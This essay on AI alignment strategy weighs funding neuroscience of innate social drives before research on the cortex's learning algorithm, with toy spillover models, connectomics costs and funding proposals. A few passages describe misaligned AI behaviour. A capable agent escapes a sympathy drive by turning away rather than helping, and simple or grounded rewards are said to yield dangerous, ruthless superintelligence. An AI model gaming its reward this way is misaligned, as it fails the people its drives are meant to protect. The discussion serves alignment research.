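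An experimenter who wants to infer a reward from a rat's lever press has to know which of two systems produced it. One is probably the striatum. Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that he thinks parts of it use a simple form of trial-and-error learning to choose among a fairly small set of actions. The other is the cortex, which builds a model of the world that the animal can use to plan. That model can include predictions of reward.

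Interpreting dopamine signals poses a similar problem. To calculate r from δ, an experimenter has to know how steeply the animal discounts the future, as well as what it expected. On its second run through the maze, the rat stepped from the junction, worth 0, into an arm worth 5, and δ was 4.5. With the correct discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives r = 4.5 + 0 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, which is correct because bare floor gives no reward. If the experimenter assumed a discount factor of 0.8, she would get r = 4.5 + 0 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the rat found bare floor slightly rewarding.

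Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain discounts future rewards exponentially. Byrnes says his friend Eli Sennesh objects to calling the brain a reinforcement learner because the term suggests that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards. He also objects that the term places reward in the environment, when the brain has to build it from internal signals. Byrnes keeps the term because he thinks AI researchers would call the brain's algorithm reinforcement learning if they found it on a software site. Much of this disagreement is about words, but the discounting matters because if the formula is wrong, every reward calculated from it will be wrong too.

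With hardly any theory of how an animal learns, researchers can therefore find out which things its drives make good or bad. They need more theory to determine how good or bad those things are.

### Circuits that use learned predictions

The case is harder when the innate circuit takes its input from the learner. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of unpleasantly strong salt water in the mouth, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state these rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt in their new state.

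If the rats had stored only a value for the lever, it would have been negative and they would have stayed away. They must have learned something more specific, such as "salt is coming", which another part of the brain could evaluate according to the body's needs. A general way to write this is:

r = g(b, p)

Here b stands for signals from the body and the innate senses, p for the learned predictions, and g for the rule that combines them. In the salt experiment, p stayed the same and b changed, so r went from negative to positive.

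Researchers could find g without a theory of the learner. They could identify the fibres that carry a prediction to the hypothalamus, stimulate them with light, and record what the circuit does when the animal is hungry, frightened or at ease. But g alone doesn't determine what will trigger a drive in ordinary life, because that also depends on p, which is set by experience.

Byrnes proposes that the brain has many such predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands. In his conversation with Patel, Marblestone placed some of them in the amygdala and said each predicts something specific, such as whether you are about to flinch or taste salt. Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. He thinks the hypothalamus triggers it when there are signs of mild danger but none of serious danger, as in tickling or a play fight. Marblestone reports that experimenters have found such circuits in tickled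 rats. This innate rule might explain why a baby laughs at peekaboo, but it can't explain why an accountant laughs at a joke about a tax inspection, because that depends on what her predictors have learned to associate with mild danger.

The sketch of sympathy depends more heavily on how the cortex learns. In the sketch, when Anna's attention leaves her own body, her cortex settles on whatever feeling best fits the rest of her thoughts, and so represents pain. This requires a cortical algorithm that can fill in a missing part of a scene from the parts that are present. Marblestone thinks the cortex may work this way, with every area able to predict any subset of its inputs from any other. He contrasts this with a language model, whose basic training is to predict only the next piece of text. But he says nobody knows what the cortex's training goal is.

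The research programme Byrnes rates highest therefore includes a step that may be possible to confirm only through the kind of work he rates lowest. He could reply that the sketch needs just one broad property of the cortex, and that AI researchers such as Yann LeCun already propose systems with a similar property. That is probably true, and it reduces the overlap between the two kinds of work, but some overlap remains.

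### From drives to adult values

Even a complete list of innate drives would not be enough to predict what an adult wants. If AlphaZero's reward for winning at Reversi were reversed, it would in effect master a game that Byrnes calls "Anti-Reversi". Nobody could work out good opening moves for that game from the reversed line of code without running the learning algorithm. Similarly, someone who knew every human drive still couldn't say whether a particular child would grow up to be a monk or a soldier.

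Predicting adult values doesn't require a map of everything the learner has learned. Marblestone cites Konrad Kording and Tim Lillicrap's argument that what a trained network does may be too complicated for anyone to follow, but that people can still explain how it came to do it by describing its architecture, learning rule, training data and goal. He wants to describe the brain in the same terms, and says he doesn't need to know how the cortex represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

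To predict what an AGI with human-like instincts would come to value, drive researchers need either the brain's learning algorithm or a good substitute. But Byrnes wants people to put off learning how to build the brain's algorithm.

### Existing reinforcement learning as a substitute

AI researchers have already built many learners that might stand in for the cortical learning algorithm. In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that designing a reward function means writing executable code, whereas people usually describe what an AGI should want in ordinary language. Code for a drive can run on any agent that accepts a reward. Programs such as MuZero also combine learned values with planning, as Byrnes thinks the brain does.

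A weak learner may behave well only because it hasn't found the alternatives. Suppose an agent with a sympathy drive sees an injured companion and gets a reward of −4 if it does nothing. Helping ends the companion's distress and the agent's own discomfort, but the effort makes the reward −3. Turning away also ends the agent's discomfort, with a reward of −0.5. An agent that has never discovered turning away will help, because −3 is better than −4, but a more capable agent will turn away.

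Designers therefore learn more from a failed test than from a successful one. If a simple agent turns away instead of helping, they have found a flaw that a smarter agent would probably find too, but if it helps, they have learned only that this agent didn't find a better option.

Simple agents in small simulated worlds also lack the concepts on which human social drives depend, such as a colleague's good opinion. Language models have such concepts, and companies already train these models partly with rewards. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* pointed out that these rewards can be quite complex, since another language model may produce them by interpreting a written statement of how the system should behave. The reader thought that many questions about rewards are the same for language models and brain-like agents.

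Language models could help researchers test single steps. Researchers could attach a small predictor to a model's internal activity and train it with an artificial pain signal whenever the text describes an injury to the model's own character. They could then see whether the predictor also responded to injuries to others, and how quickly that response disappeared if training continued. This would test the arithmetic in the example with three cortical cells, but not the whole drive, because the model formed its concepts by imitating human text and doesn't keep learning afterwards as a brain does. Marblestone told Patel that researchers can look inside existing language models but can't do the same with a brain-like learner, because nobody has built one.

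Existing learning algorithms are good enough for much of the early work on drives, so neuroscientists can begin it without a theory of the cortex. But evidence that a set of drives keeps a powerful brain-like AGI kind would have to come from a system close to that AGI. Some of the most important tests will therefore have to wait until such a system exists, even if researchers understand the drives many years earlier.

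### Rewards that help a learner become capable

The two lines of research are also not independent if research on drives makes AI more capable. Marblestone gives a reason to expect a good deal of spillover, meaning progress in one line that results from work in the other.

Marblestone suspects that the brain's many innate training signals work together like a school curriculum, whereas machine learning researchers like mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word. Patel took this to mean that better reward functions are a large part of why people learn so much from so little experience, and Marblestone broadly agreed. In Asterisk, Marblestone mentions rewards for play and exploration, which bring an animal little immediate benefit but help it learn skills that matter later.

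A young songbird shows how large the effect could be. Suppose its song has ten positions with two possible notes at each, so there are 1,024 possible songs. If the bird gets a reward only for a perfect song, it will need about 1,000 random attempts on average. If it gets a reward or punishment after every note, it knows after one attempt which notes were wrong and can sing the song perfectly on the second. The bird could have the same memory in both cases, with only the reward function different.

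Patel added that this could explain how a small genome builds an intelligent brain. A reward function may take only a line of code, so the genome would have room for a thousand. He also suggested that social learning made a larger cortex worth having, because a child could learn to make a spear from an elder instead of inventing it. Marblestone was unsure but leaned towards the view that the mouse cortex already has much of the same potential, and that humans make more use of it because of their social instincts.

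Byrnes disagrees about what this means for AI. He says people can do things language models can't, such as founding and running innovative companies, but "not because of their reward functions". He thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough for a misaligned superintelligence far more capable than any person.

Byrnes and Marblestone draw on the same picture of the brain, so their disagreement matters for the proposal. People who build AI for its power have little to gain from drive research if Byrnes is right, but should follow it closely if Marblestone is.

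Learning to drive is a disputed example for Marblestone's side. Byrnes contrasts the 30 hours of practice a person needs with the 15 years and $5 billion engineers have spent on self-driving cars. One reader objected that people have spent more than a century redesigning roads, signs and rules to suit human eyes and habits, and that learner drivers have already watched cars for years. A second reader agreed, and added that reward functions matter but don't seem to be the main cause of the gap. Byrnes replied that he doesn't credit people with better reward functions.

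Language models are better evidence for his position. They learned language without any drive to make eye contact or listen to a parent, although they needed far more text than a child hears. Marblestone accepts this. He told Patel that, in Byrnes's view as he understood it, a system probably needs far fewer drives to be smart than to have human-like ethics, and one that starts as a language model might need even fewer.

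Developers may also find usable rewards without drawing on biology. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to learn from measurements in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and "likes". Byrnes quotes their claim that there is "no shortage of grounded signals" in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He thinks training on such rewards would produce dangerous AIs, though they might still be capable.

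### Curiosity and sympathy

Byrnes divides possible drives into three categories in *Two subsystems*. Category A contains human drives that an AGI may need in order to be intelligent, such as curiosity. Category B contains all other human drives, such as the wish to be kind to friends. Category C contains anything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to predict stock prices correctly. His proposal works best if drive researchers can limit their work to Category B.

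Curiosity clearly belongs in Category A. DeepMind's first Atari programs scored almost nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player must do many things correctly before earning any points. In 2018 Yuri Burda, Harrison Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI gave an agent an extra reward for novelty. In simplified form, its reward was:

total reward = r + βe

Here r is the game's own reward, e is larger when the agent sees something unfamiliar, and β sets how much novelty counts. The agent beat the average human score. A reward of this kind helps with almost any task that requires exploration, so developing one is capability research.

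Burda and Edwards didn't need to study the hypothalamus, so drive research could get only limited credit for such advances. But artificial curiosity is still crude. An agent that seeks whatever it can't predict may sit in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next picture. Children soon get bored with static, and if neuroscientists worked out why, AI companies could use the answer.

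Sympathy is a much better candidate for Category B. An agent that didn't care about anyone's pain could learn physics just as well. A simulation could test this by giving identical learners the same experiences, removing one drive at a time and measuring which skills get worse. If removing sympathy reduced only the agent's willingness to help, Byrnes's distinction would hold for that drive.

It holds less well for approval. Marblestone imagined feeling ashamed because LeCun had heard him explain LeCun's theory badly. That shame would be a social emotion, but it would also make him get the theory right next time. The wish for approval leads people to copy those they admire, accept correction and practise what others praise. Patel mentioned the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on foods that are poisonous unless the cook follows a long procedure. It may be that nobody in the community knows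 why each step is necessary, so a child who didn't care about doing things the accepted way might skip one. A wish for approval could make an AI that learned from people this way more skilful.

Some spillover may come from the machinery that the drives share. Byrnes's answer to the symbol grounding problem is a learned predictor, which lets a fixed circuit in one person's brain respond to the thought of another. An engineer could use the same kind of predictor to attach reward to any concept a machine has learned, including "market share" or "the enemy's radar". Marblestone expects any brain-like AGI that uses learned concepts to need something similar. Research on how these predictors work would therefore help people build Category C motives as well as compassionate ones.

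The narrower question of what makes a person treat someone as a friend or an enemy seems much safer. Designers would learn from the answer whom an agent cares about, and it would hardly make the agent better at anything else. So research on some individual drives can bear on both safety and capability, and a single paper on sympathy could contribute to both.

### A toy model of spillover

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much spillover would undermine the proposal. Suppose understanding the cortical algorithm requires another 90 units of work and researchers do 9 a year, so they will finish in 10 years. Understanding the social drives requires 50 units, and researchers do 1 a year, so that will take 50 years.

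If funders move 2 units a year from the cortical work to the drive work, the cortical work takes 90/7, or about 12.9 years, and the drive work takes 50/3, or about 16.7 years. The drive work still finishes second, but the gap shrinks from 40 years to less than 4.

Let s be the amount of cortical progress that each unit of drive work yields as a by-product, and m the number of units that funders move each year. The times are then:

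years to the cortex = 90 / (9 − m + s(1 + m))

years to the drives = 50 / (1 + m)

For each unit of funding that funders move from cortical research to research on innate drives, cortical progress loses 1 unit a year and regains s units. Moving money therefore delays the cortical result only if s is below 1.

| Spillover s | Cortex, nothing moved | Cortex, 2 units moved | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
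| 0 | 10.0 years | 12.9 years | 2.9 years later |
| 0.5 | 9.5 years | 10.6 years | 1.1 years later |
| 1 | 9.0 years | 9.0 years | None |
| 1.5 | 8.6 years | 7.8 years | 0.7 years earlier |

A spillover of 1.5 means that work on drives advances the learner more than work on the learner itself does. This could happen if cortical research had used up its easy discoveries and drive research had not. Marblestone's argument from neglect supports this possibility. If AI researchers have substantially mastered architectures and learning rules but barely explored training signals, the next useful idea for capability may well come from training signals. The stronger that argument is as a reason to fund drive research, the more spillover one should expect from that research.

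High spillover doesn't necessarily defeat the argument about order. With s at 1.5, the move still brings the result on the drives forward from 50 years to 16.7, while the cortical result comes only 0.7 years sooner. Someone who cares only about the gap between the two results would approve, but someone who wants more time for every kind of alignment research would not. Funders could also make the two results arrive together. With no spillover, they would have to move about 2.6 units a year, and both results would arrive after 14 years. With s at 1.5, they would have to move about 6.7 units a year, and both would arrive after 6.5 years.

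Adding new money to drive research has a different effect from moving money out of cortical research. Suppose a donor adds 2 units a year to drive research and cortical researchers keep all 9 of theirs. With s at 0.5, the cortical result comes after 8.6 years instead of 9.5. In this case any spillover above zero brings the result sooner, because cortical research loses no funding.

Dependence can matter more than spillover. Suppose s is zero, but researchers can't begin the last 20 units of drive work until they know the cortical algorithm. With 2 units moved, they finish the first 30 units in 10 years, wait until the algorithm is known at 12.9 years, and then need another 6.7 years, for a total of about 19.5. No amount of money for drive research could get it finished before the cortical research. Byrnes's aim of understanding the most important 20% of the circuitry helps, because a partial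 account could leave out some of the work that depends on the cortical algorithm.

The model relies on the false assumptions that researchers are interchangeable and that discoveries come at a steady rate. Nobody has measured s, and it surely varies between projects. A funder would find a judgement about each project more useful than an average for all drive research.

### Grading research tasks

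The table grades some typical projects. The grades are judgements based on the arguments above. A project with low marks in both columns is a good candidate to go ahead before anyone understands the cortex.

| Research task | Dependence on a theory of the learner | Spillover into capability | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping a parenting circuit in mice | Low | Low | The mouse supplies the learner, and a rule for responding to pups has few other uses. |
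| Comparing related species with different social instincts | Low | Low | If the learners are similar, differences in behaviour point to the drives. |
| Finding innate detectors for faces and voices | Low | Low to medium | The detectors work before learning, but they could help a machine to attend to people and learn from them. |
| Working out what marks someone as a friend or an enemy | Medium | Low | The animal has to learn who is who, but the result mainly affects whom it cares about. |
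| Measuring how hunger, fear and loneliness combine | Medium | Low to medium | Choices show which need wins. Exact rewards require an estimate of what the animal expected, and engineers could reuse the rules for balancing goals. |
| Testing sympathy in simulated agents | Medium | Low | Existing learners can expose obvious flaws, but success in a weak agent proves little. |
| Testing the wish for approval in simulated agents | Medium | Medium | The same drive may make an agent better at imitation and at accepting correction. |
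| Working out curiosity, play and imitation | Medium | High | These drives exist largely to help an animal learn. |
| Tracing how learned predictors feed innate circuits | High | Medium to high | The predictors belong to the learner, and engineers could use them to attach reward to any concept. |
| Predicting adult values from drives and upbringing | High | High | A model that did this well would have to contain something close to a human learner. |
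| Modelling how dopamine changes the striatum and cortex | High | High | This is research on the learner itself, and any convenient reward will do for the experiments. |

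## Shared tools, money and people

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the connections between them. Researchers who study innate drives want connectomes of the hypothalamus and brainstem to trace innate circuits from their inputs to their outputs. But the same microscopes and software can map the cortex, and at least one well-funded company plans to use them to look for the cortex's learning algorithm.

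### Making a connectome

The finest fibres in the brain are too thin for an ordinary light microscope to separate. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two methods that use electrons instead of light. In one, a machine cuts preserved tissue into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and collects them on a tape, and an electron microscope photographs each slice. In the other, the microscope photographs the top of a block of tissue, a blade shaves off that layer, and the microscope photographs the new surface. A third method, expansion microscopy, makes the tissue swell until a light microscope can separate its fibres. Expansion also makes particular molecules easier to label and cell types easier to tell apart.

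Software then traces each neuron from one image to the next. Even rare errors matter because the fibres are long. If a fibre crosses 10,000 slices and the software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it at each one, the chance of tracing the whole fibre correctly is about 37% (0.9999^10,000). People therefore have to proofread the results. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, checking the map of one fly's brain still takes years of human effort.

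Andrew Payne, who wrote *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* with Marblestone, runs E11 Bio, a nonprofit that is trying to remove most of this proofreading. Its method makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode (E11 Bio, 2024). Ten proteins, each present or absent, would give 1,024 combinations. If the software loses a fibre in a damaged patch, it can look for the same barcode on the other side. E11 claims that reducing proofreading "could address 95% of current costs", and that its light microscopes can match electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost.

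Boxuan Zhao's group at the University of Illinois maps connections between neurons with RNA barcodes instead of images. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* explains that the group gives each neuron a barcode, which proteins carry to the junctions where the neuron meets others. The researchers isolate these junctions and read which two barcodes occur together. They have used the method on more than 1,000 neurons in a mouse circuit from the brainstem to the cerebellum.

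### From worms to mice

The first complete connectome, of a roundworm with about 300 neurons, took a decade. By 2021 researchers had mapped eight worms in two years. Fruit flies came next. Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain* describes a female's brain, which a team photographed in more than 7,000 slices. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced a map of a male's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (2026) reports that this map contains more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types.

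The best-known map of a mammal's brain covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. More than 150 scientists worked on it for seven years, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. They recorded neural activity while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into about 25,000 slices. The map shows more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. The data fill 1.6 petabytes.

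A whole mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so mapping one with the same method would produce roughly 800 petabytes of data. The next projects cover much smaller volumes. Google Research is helping to map 2–3% of a mouse brain, around the hippocampus, in one of the 11 projects of BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes a plan to map a piece of 10 cubic millimetres.

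The human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's. Forrest Collman, who leads the Allen Institute's mouse project, told Zimmer (2025) that mapping all of it still felt outside the range of what is possible. Byrnes would most like to see a human map, and in 2023 he thought it was "not crazy to hope for" whole human connectomes in the 2030s.

Marblestone and Payne write that a mouse connectome, once expected to cost a billion dollars, could soon cost about $30 million. That figure depends on almost eliminating proofreading. Suppose proofreading accounts for $950 million of the billion, and the cost of everything else falls from $50 million to $5 million. To reach $30 million, automation would have to cut the cost of proofreading by about 97%. If it cut that cost by only 90%, the map would cost $100 million. In 2023, a software engineer at a Princeton connectomics laboratory told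 Byrnes that it was somewhat optimistic to expect a whole mouse map in roughly a decade.

### What a wiring map reveals

Byrnes argued in 2023 that better connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, would help research on innate drives much more than research on the cortex. On his theory, experience produces most of the detailed wiring of an adult cortex, so a map of it would mostly show what the brain had learned and give only indirect evidence of the learning rule. He also thinks further maps would add little because neuroscientists already have a huge literature on the structure of the cortex.

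He expects the genome to specify most of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a map would show the circuits that researchers want to understand, not just the result of one animal's experience. Researchers have seldom traced the small circuits there unless a disease gave them a reason to, as obesity did for hunger. A whole-brain map would include all of them.

The two fly maps suggest this could work. Male flies court females without learning how, so comparing the sexes should help identify innate social circuits. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* lists 289 neurons found only in males, 71 only in females, and 138 in both but with different shapes and connections. These are probably counts of cell types, not single cells. About 90% of the male-only ones showed activity in *doublesex* or *fruitless*, two genes that control sexual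 development.

Januszewski and Jain also show a route from light-sensitive cells in the male's eye to a neuron that controls movement. One cell type on this route exists only in males and has a role in courtship. Researchers who study drives would like to find similar routes in a mammal. But there are only two complete fly brains to compare, so some of the differences may be between individuals rather than between the sexes.

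A wiring map also doesn't explain by itself how a brain works. Biologists have had the worm's connectome for about forty years, but Jain and Lichtman concede that nobody has combined the animal's genes, wiring and behaviour into a single account. An ordinary wiring map omits most of the chemistry, including neuropeptides. Byrnes accepts that researchers would need labels for these molecules, follow-up experiments and much interpretation.

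Byrnes's claim that cortical maps reveal little about learning is harder to assess. The mouse cortex project, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), was partly meant to improve AI. A cortical map also contains general facts that don't depend on one animal's experience, such as which types of cell connect to which. O'Reilly's theory of cortical learning relies on one such fact, the contrast between weak and strong connections in the pulvinar. But anatomists discovered that contrast without a connectome, which supports Byrnes's view that new maps would add only a little to what they already know.

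Byrnes's argument that cortical maps are harmless applies best to a single map. Jain and Lichtman want to compare connectomes from animals of different ages and with different training. If researchers mapped many trained and untrained mice, they could estimate which connections the training had changed, and that is much closer to the learning rule than a single map of the final result. They would need many animals because mapping a brain destroys it. Cheaper connectomes, which Byrnes welcomes for the hypothalamus, would make such a study possible and so weaken his argument.

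Small brain maps help cortical research more than research on drives. The cortex repeats similar circuits, so researchers can learn about much of it from one cubic millimetre. But the neurons behind parental care send fibres from the hypothalamus to the midbrain and the amygdala, so a small block of hypothalamus would contain only the beginning of that circuit. Researchers studying drives need maps of whole brains, which in mammals also include the cortex.

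Maps of deep structures can also help research on learning. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue* reports that researchers gained new insight into how the brain learns by tracing neurons from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster in the brainstem. They also found the longest brain cell ever measured in a mouse.

### Partial copies of a brain

The 2026 essay against whole brain emulation raises a further worry about using maps to build simulations. Its author thinks a faithful computer copy of a person could help humanity survive the arrival of AGI, because the copy would start with human values. But researchers would first learn to imitate parts of the brain, such as one neuron's behaviour over several days or the workings of a patch of cortex, and AI companies could use these partial emulations long before anyone had copied a whole person. The author therefore considers it quite bad to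 solve only part of the problem, anywhere from 5% to 95%.

The essay argues that a partial copy could be dangerous because researchers who can't measure some part of the brain will be tempted to train an AI model to fill the gap. Training a model to work well is much easier than making it work as a human brain does, so the combined system could become more capable while losing its human character. Jain and Lichtman propose using AI to fill similar gaps in ordinary neuroscience. They want it to estimate synapse strengths and other missing quantities from recordings of brain activity, and to predict how signals would spread through a column of cortex.

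The essay's author tentatively exempts connectomics, but anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and the methods would spread as people changed jobs. Byrnes is more hopeful. Like the essay's author, he expects someone to understand the brain well enough to build AGI before anyone can emulate a person. But he thinks that if complete human connectomes were already on a hard drive by then, emulation might follow soon enough to be useful, given secrecy and luck. The essay's author doubts that such a large project could keep its discoveries secret.

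This objection applies more strongly to simulations than to maps. An ordinary wiring map doesn't show how neurons change over hours or days, and the author considers those changes essential to learning and thinking. On Byrnes's theory, a simulated hypothalamus would be of little use as a general AI because it would contain almost none of the brain's learning system. The riskiest work would be building a trained simulation of the cortex that could itself learn.

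### A company looking for the cortical algorithm

Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who played a key role in developing Internet Explorer, founded the company Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that Lux Capital and Google Ventures had agreed to be major investors. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, reports that the company has since raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation and, citing WIRED, that about a fifth of the money came from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos.

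Flourish plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. One focus will be cortical columns, vertical groups of neurons that some neuroscientists regard as the repeating unit of the cortex. A neuroscientist at the company has said it wants to collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

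The company says it aims to cut AI's energy use more than tenfold. It also plans to release a continuously learning model for consumer devices. Saving energy seems harmless, but Byrnes expects continuous learning to make language models more ruthless.

Flourish is betting against Byrnes's view of cortical maps. If he is right, its microscopes will reveal little about how the cortex learns. The investment means that he can't count on cortical research staying slow and academic, and that a company is ready to use any useful clue in a published cortical map. It isn't evidence that he is wrong, since investors back many ideas that fail.

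Other investors are funding work with a similar goal. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that began in late 2025, has raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation to train AI with less data and computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). People learn from far less data than language models do, so a discovery about the cortex could interest that company too, whether or not it studies brains.

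### Researchers who contribute to both lines

The nonprofit Astera Institute employs both Byrnes, the main advocate of leaving the cortical algorithm for later, and O'Reilly, who published a detailed theory of that algorithm in June 2026. It also funds drive research outside medicine, although Byrnes works on theory and doesn't run a laboratory.

O'Reilly argues that a theory of cortical learning must describe a method that is powerful enough to produce human-level intelligence, fits the brain's known circuits, and has a plausible chemical mechanism. He thinks only backpropagation is powerful enough. It sends information about an error back through a network so that each connection can change in the direction that reduces the error. Companies already use it to train language models. O'Reilly's theory describes how the cortex could approximate backpropagation, and anyone can run many of his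 simulations in a web browser.

If he is right, AI companies already have the most powerful part of the cortical algorithm, which leaves researchers less time to understand the drives. Slowing down research on the cortex would also protect less than Byrnes hopes, because the only secrets left would be how the cortex arranges its areas and how it keeps learning.

O'Reilly co-wrote the 2017 paper in favour of giving AI social drives, so he doesn't oppose drive research. Marblestone has also worked on both lines of research. He co-wrote the 2016 paper on neuroscience and deep learning, and he co-founded Convergent Research, the organisation behind E11 Bio. A funder therefore can't easily support one line of research by choosing people who aren't involved in the other.

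### Five brains for $150 million

Marblestone and Payne have made the most detailed proposal for redirecting effort, in an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They ask Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. A temporary nonprofit would use the money to map the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat.

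They chose the animals for their different social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are fiercely territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Tree shrews are also more closely related to primates than the other two are. Researchers could look for brain wiring that all the animals share and wiring that differs with their behaviour.

The animals in this plan differ in many ways besides their social instincts, and the plan leaves out the meadow vole, a less monogamous relative of the prairie vole. Comparing the two voles would isolate the wiring for pair bonds much better than comparing a vole with a mole-rat. With only one brain for each species except mice, researchers couldn't tell whether an unusual connection was typical of the species or unique to that animal.

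The team would also follow an ambitious schedule, releasing a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres in the first year and a complete male mouse brain, fifty times the volume, by the end of the second. Marblestone and Payne both have a stake in the technology, since the project would use E11's methods and follow an organisational model that Convergent Research pioneered.

The sequence of releases is a bigger problem for anyone who accepts Byrnes's argument about order. The complete mouse map, including the cortex, would come out in the second year, and the team would focus on labelling the reward circuits in the third. A funder could reverse this sequence without changing the microscopes. The team would photograph the whole brain, but proofread the hypothalamus, the brainstem and their connections first. Anyone could still trace the cortex from the public images, but they would have to pay for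 the proofreading.

Marblestone and Payne don't try to keep the benefits separate. They also promise a wiring template for energy-efficient computer chips and training for students in brain-inspired AI engineering. Both make the project easier to sell to Congress, but both could also speed up AI.

### Grants, prizes and fellowships

Mapping a different region next might cost very little extra. Google is helping to map 10 to 15 cubic millimetres of the mouse brain around the hippocampus. The whole mouse hypothalamus is roughly the same size, so a team with the same equipment could map it instead, although the map would cut off its long connections. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* invites applications until February 2027 to develop tools for brain-wide mapping, with no upper limit on budgets. An applicant could test these tools on the hypothalamus and brainstem.

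Much drive research already depends on medical grants. Marblestone and Payne mention autism, depression and binge eating as disorders that better maps might explain, and weight-loss drugs act on the hypothalamus. A medical agency can therefore pay for drive research without taking a position on AI. But it has less reason to study drives that rarely cause illness, such as the wish for a friend's approval, or to ask for a reward function that a programmer could use.

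A prize would suit that second task. For example, judges could give entrants recordings from the hypothalamus of a mouse that is hungry, cold and alone, and ask them to predict how often it will press one lever for food and another for company. The winning formula would have to work for combinations of needs that the entrants had never seen. A prize costs nothing if everyone fails, but it does little to help a laboratory that can't afford the experiments.

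Fellowships would address Byrnes's complaint that researchers with a talent for algorithms neglect the hypothalamus. Fifty fellowships at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, a third of the annual cost of the five-brain project. If the fellows had previously studied the cortex, cortical research would lose fifty skilled people.

### New money and moved money

The table compares these sums. The last two rows each cover a single centre in NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* programme, one at the Allen Institute and one at Harvard, and their amounts come from the centres' grant records.

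| Project | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion in one funding round | AI that needs less data and computing power |
| Flourish | $500 million in one funding round | Brain-inspired AI, including research on cortical columns |
| BRAIN CONNECTS, 11 projects | $150 million | Tools and trial maps for whole-brain connectomics |
| Five-brain proposal | $150 million over five years | Open maps for comparing social instincts |
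| One mouse connectome | About $30 million, on Marblestone and Payne's estimate | A complete wiring map |
| Allen Institute centre | $5.65 million in fiscal 2024 | Electron microscopy for a whole mouse brain |
| Harvard centre | $3.34 million in fiscal 2024 | Mouse connectomics |

The sums aren't strictly comparable, because a company also has to spend its funding on computers, engineers and products. But Bezos's reported share of the Flourish round, about $100 million, would cover two thirds of the five-brain project.

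Drive research can't draw on the companies' money, because their investors expect a return, so only governments and charities can move funds to it from cortical research. Flourish would spend $100 million a year if it spread its $500 million evenly over the five years in which it expects a breakthrough. If a government moved $30 million a year from cortical mapping to the five-brain project, Flourish's spending would continue unchanged. Universities would publish less about the cortex, so a private company would own a larger share of what was learned about it.

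In the toy model of moved effort, new money for research on drives can't delay work on the cortical algorithm, because it leaves cortical budgets unchanged. In practice, the difference between new and moved money is smaller, because both lines of research compete for the same equipment and specialists. A new hypothalamus project might at first hire engineers away from cortical projects, which would have much the same effect as moving money.

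Later the effect could reverse. About $50 million of the five-brain budget would buy equipment, and the other $100 million would cover running costs. If those costs are the same for each brain, mapping a sixth brain would cost about $20 million, while a team that had to buy the equipment first would pay about $70 million. Marblestone and Payne want to open the facility to outside users in the fifth year, and a company interested in the cortex could then get a map at the lower cost.

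Cutting cortical research without moving the money to research on innate drives can hurt both fields. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that the Trump administration cancelled two grants worth more than $4 million for mapping more of the mouse brain. The teams were developing tools that researchers studying innate drives could also have used.

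A funder who mainly wants to change the order of discovery can reduce these side effects by funding work that mostly helps research on innate drives, such as proofreading the wiring map of the hypothalamus, labelling its neuropeptides and testing its circuits in living animals. A company looking for the cortical algorithm would have little use for the results, whereas faster microscopes and better tracing software would help both kinds of research.
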